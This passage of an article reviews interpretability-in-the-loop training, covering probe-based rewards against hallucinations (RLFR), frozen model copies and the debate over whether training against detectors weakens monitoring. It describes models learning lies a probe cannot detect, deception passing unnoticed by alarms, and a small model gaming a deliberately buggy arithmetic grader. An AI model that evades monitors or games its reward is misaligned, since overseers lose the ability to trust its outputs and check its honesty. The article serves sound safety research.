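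Developers would also be limited to choosing among the parts that the autoencoder finds and people label correctly. Anything the autoencoder misses would still enter the weights. McGrath calls the current way of reading gradients "somewhat hacky" and warns that a feature's meaning can drift during training. So far, the techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours.

### Four probes and a frozen copy

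In Goodfire's first published demonstration, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, rather than dividing up the gradient. They applied this method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), to *hallucinations*, false claims that a model presents as true. A program can check the answer to a sum with very little computation, but checking every claim in a biography takes a person or a large model with web search.

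The researchers gave Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, questions from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the claims in those answers and checked them with web search. Prasad and colleagues used its labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations:

- The *localisation* probe finds the words that make up each claim.
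- The *classification* probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination.
- The *retraction* probe grades attempts to withdraw a false claim.
- The *correction* probe grades attempts to replace it with a true one.

On held-out data, the classification probe scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, and the other three scored 0.88.

When the classification probe flags a claim, the system shows the claim to the model again in a separate context. The model then writes a response that maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, an answer called Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion, and the trained model added that he had won seven titles.

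The reward is the product of three scores: one from the relevant probe, one for legibility, and one for staying on the subject. A response that scores 0.9 from the probe but 0 for legibility therefore gets no reward. The original Gemma writes out the scores for legibility and staying on the subject. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers adjusted the rewards to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40.

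The model in training writes each response, and a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads it. The reward probes use the frozen copy's activations, so the same words always get the same grade, and the model can raise its grade only by writing something different. If the probes used the activations of the model in training, the grade for a false correction might rise from 0.2 to 0.8 because the activations had changed, even if the words were the same.

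### Where the 58% comes from

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 prompts not used in training. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, divides this reduction into three parts. Of every 100 hallucinations by the original model, about 10 disappear because training has changed how the model answers. Another 35 disappear because corrections earlier in the answer make later errors less likely. A net 12.5 disappear because the model corrects or retracts them.

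Running the trained model without the probes would give only the first part of the reduction, about 10%. Getting the full 58% would require running the probes as the model writes, generating 32 responses to each flagged claim, and using the reward probes to help choose the best.

Much of the second part doesn't depend on training either. When the researchers inserted the untrained model's own corrections into its answers, the in-context reduction was 24.9%. With both monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model's overall reduction was about 31%, so reinforcement learning and the choice among 32 responses account for a little less than half of the 58%.

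The trained model hallucinates less while making almost as many claims as the original, an average of 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1, so greater caution may explain a small part of the in-context reduction in hallucinations.

With 32 responses per claim, the probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model fixed 22% of those it was shown and properly retracted another 36%, so it fixed or retracted about a third of all its hallucinations. In a similar test, about 15% of the claims the probes flagged were not hallucinations, and "correcting" a true claim can introduce an error.

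Training had little effect on performance on other tasks. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point.

### Who judged what was true?

Gemini labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results. If it labels a common misconception as true, the probes will learn to do the same, and the evaluation will count the misconception as correct. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that using Gemini for both makes most labels consistent by construction. They checked samples by hand, but a full evaluation by human fact-checkers, or at least by an unrelated model, would be more convincing.

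Computing rewards with probes is much cheaper than with Gemini. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. Goodfire gives an inconsistent figure of roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps, but the saving is large either way. Neither comparison seems to include the cost of having Gemini label the probes' training data.

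Instead of using probes, a developer could ask Gemma to grade its own corrections in writing. The researchers compared the two methods by generating 256 responses to each hallucination and using each method to choose the best one. The responses chosen with probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations contain information about quality that its written grades leave out. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, and Gemma was not trained on those labels to write its grades. Fine-tuning it to do so would make the comparison fairer.

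### The objection to training on a detector

Many people who work on AI safety think that developers shouldn't train on interpretability tools at all. Byrnes (2026) quotes two well-known versions of the argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the Most Forbidden Technique".

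Suppose a model tells 100 lies and a probe detects 90 of them. Training that penalises detected lies might make the model stop lying, or it might leave 30 lies that the probe can't detect. The probe detects nothing in either case, so developers can't use it to tell whether the model is honest. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) confirms that such failures occur.

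The critics want to protect an independent check on the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers use interpretability as a test set, to examine a finished model but not to train it. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* made the related point that a developer who trains only on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and after that its activations. If the developer trains on the activations as well, no deeper level remains to check.

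The essay defends research on this kind of training. It points out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and sees no reason in principle why they should train on a model's outputs but not on its activations. It also doubts that interpretability works well enough yet to serve as a test set. Interpretability includes many tools, and damage to a linear probe need not extend to the others.

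### Do the probes survive?

Goodfire first replies that the reward probes in its experiment still worked after training. Responses selected using the probes were equally successful whether the probes were run on activations from the original Gemma or from the trained model. This result comes from one training run, and Prasad and colleagues say that more training could change it.

It may also be an easy test. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes four models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the original models' (the average cosine was at least 0.9998, where 1 means identical), and a probe's accuracy hardly changed. The study left these models out of its main analysis because they had changed too little to test whether a probe survives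 change. If RLFR altered Gemma's activations as little, the survival of its probes is weak evidence that they would withstand larger changes.

No outside group seems to have replicated the hallucination result as of October 2026. In the closest independent test, *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) aimed to reduce *reasoning theatre*, where a model keeps writing out its reasoning after it could already state the right answer. As in RLFR, their probe reads a frozen copy of the model. An answer that scores above a threshold on the probe earns no reward, even if correct.

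On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the share of answers flagged by the probe fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4.1, which wasn't given the probe's scores, rated 73% of the trained model's answers free of theatre, compared with 49% for ordinary training. A penalty on length made answers shorter but increased the theatre, so the probe did more than reward brevity. The results elsewhere were weaker. On GSM8K, the reported reduction of about 100% was a drop from three flagged answers in 500 to none.

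Parekh and Goyal also labelled new LiveCodeBench answers without the probe, and found that the original probe still separated the two kinds perfectly after training. That is better than the 0.928 it scored on held-out data when they built it, so the new examples may have been unusually easy. The final model solved 24 of 131 programming problems, while a model given ordinary training solved 28. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the accuracy gain they report from the best point during training.

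*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the frozen copy for a different purpose. Its probe rewards a model for writing useful training tasks. A probe can be accurate overall and still give nearly the same reward to every task that the current model writes, which leaves the model little to learn from. The method therefore uses the probe's logit as the reward, because probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 are almost equal but their logits are about 3.9 and 4.6.

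Fel and colleagues at Goodfire tested a wider range of models and tasks, including language models with up to 32 billion parameters. The original probe remained largely reliable when it was used only to score what the model wrote. It often became much less reliable when training also followed the gradient through the probe, which changes the activations that the probe reads. In most settings, a new linear probe trained on the finished model could detect the concept again. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) likewise found that the training method determined whether a probe remained accurate, and that retrained probes regained high accuracy.

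However, retraining a probe requires labelled examples from the new model. These are easy to get for toxic language, which other classifiers can recognise, but would be much harder to get for deception that nobody has noticed.

### Separate tools for training and testing

Goodfire's second reply is to train with some interpretability tools and test with others. McGrath argues that the two jobs need different tools anyway. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a developer can examine a model slowly and thoroughly before releasing it. He suggests sparse autoencoders for training. For testing, he suggests *activation oracles*, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate on their own.

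This would work only if the tools fail in different ways. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods share an assumption about how models represent information, and McGrath acknowledges that such shared principles limit how independent the tools can be. He calls the solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before being used on a frontier model.

### Beliefs that the reward can't change

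Byrnes accepts the objection for language models. He calls training them directly on interpretability tools "almost definitely a very bad idea" unless the tools become good enough to detect every problematic thought. But he thinks a different kind of system could use such a reward safely, and gives the human brain as his example.

People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to a belief, which is part of a learned model of the world. Yet this unpleasant feedback doesn't usually teach people to stop believing their friends can suffer.

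Byrnes explains this by proposing that the brain learns beliefs and desires separately. Someone who hears that a friend is ill gets a negative reward, which changes what they want and may lead them to help. The belief changes only if it predicts events badly. The reward can therefore depend on a belief without directly distorting it. A language model has no such separation, because the same training signal can change any of its weights.

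In February 2026, Byrnes added that even under this arrangement, if the system happens to deceive someone without setting off an alarm, the reward will still encourage it to do so again. RLFR has the same weakness. The frozen copy prevents training from changing the activations that the reward probes read, but the model can still happen to produce false statements that the probes rate highly. Gemini's web searches could catch those statements in the hallucination experiment, but a developer trying to remove a hidden intention might have no comparable check.

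One reader suggested using gradient routing so that the reward changes only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable.

### When the output is enough

A probe is also unnecessary when a simpler check exists. In July 2026, a researcher trained a model with half a billion parameters to do arithmetic, using a grader with a deliberate bug that made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt included that result as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model copied the hint every time, and its real accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

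A probe detected the cheating almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint detected it every time. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe scored only 0.565, close to chance. The researcher then changed the grader to require written steps, hoping to produce a disguised form of cheating that only a probe could find, but the model learned to do the arithmetic instead. The experiment used one small model and single training runs, so larger models might behave differently.

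Hallucinations are a better case for probes, because outside checks exist but require too many resources to run at every step. Probes might be even more valuable for properties that the output doesn't show. Fel and colleagues distinguish between *expressing* a concept and *relying* on it. Readers can see whether a report on a job applicant mentions gender, but not whether the applicant's score depended on it.

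To discourage reliance, they add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L=R+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z,v)^2\big],$$

where $R$ is the usual loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\nu(z,v)$ measures how much the output responds to the concept's direction $v$ in the activations $z$. If changing the gender direction moves an applicant's score by 0.3, the penalty is 0.09 before multiplication by $\lambda$. The model may still represent gender, but training discourages it from using gender in the score.

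They tested this on photographs of birds in which the background always matched the type of bird, so the model could fit the data by learning either one. With the penalty, a vision model reached the highest accuracy possible for that setup on its worst group of images. They also reduced sycophancy in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference data.

This is closer to McGrath's proposal than RLFR is, because it selects which of two lessons the model learns from the same data. It also fits his principle, since the model can still do the task by learning to recognise the birds. However, the penalty's gradient has to pass through the model's own activations, so a frozen copy can't protect it.

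### What would settle the dispute

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists several open questions, including whether training against a probe also breaks other kinds of tool and whether the technique achieves anything that existing methods can't. The author also worries about retraining probes repeatedly during training, and guesses that this would make the technique more effective but the finished model harder to monitor.

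Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmful answers support only half of that guess. At the same level of usefulness, a fixed direction in a frozen copy of the model reduced harmfulness more than continually updated probes did and left the trained model easier to monitor.

Goodfire would need to show that tools it never used in training still work on the trained model. It could start with models in which someone has deliberately planted bad behaviour. Suppose a detector kept out of training catches 90 of 100 known lies before training. If 20 lies remain after training and the detector catches 18, monitoring works as well as before. If it catches only 5, the critics are right that training weakens monitoring, even though the model lies less.

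The critics would need to show that the damage spreads to other kinds of tool under the precautions Goodfire recommends. They would also need to show that these tools find problems other tests miss, since otherwise little would be lost. One reader of the essay argues that the evidence has to come before companies adopt the technique, because they will probably assume a useful method is safe until someone shows it isn't.
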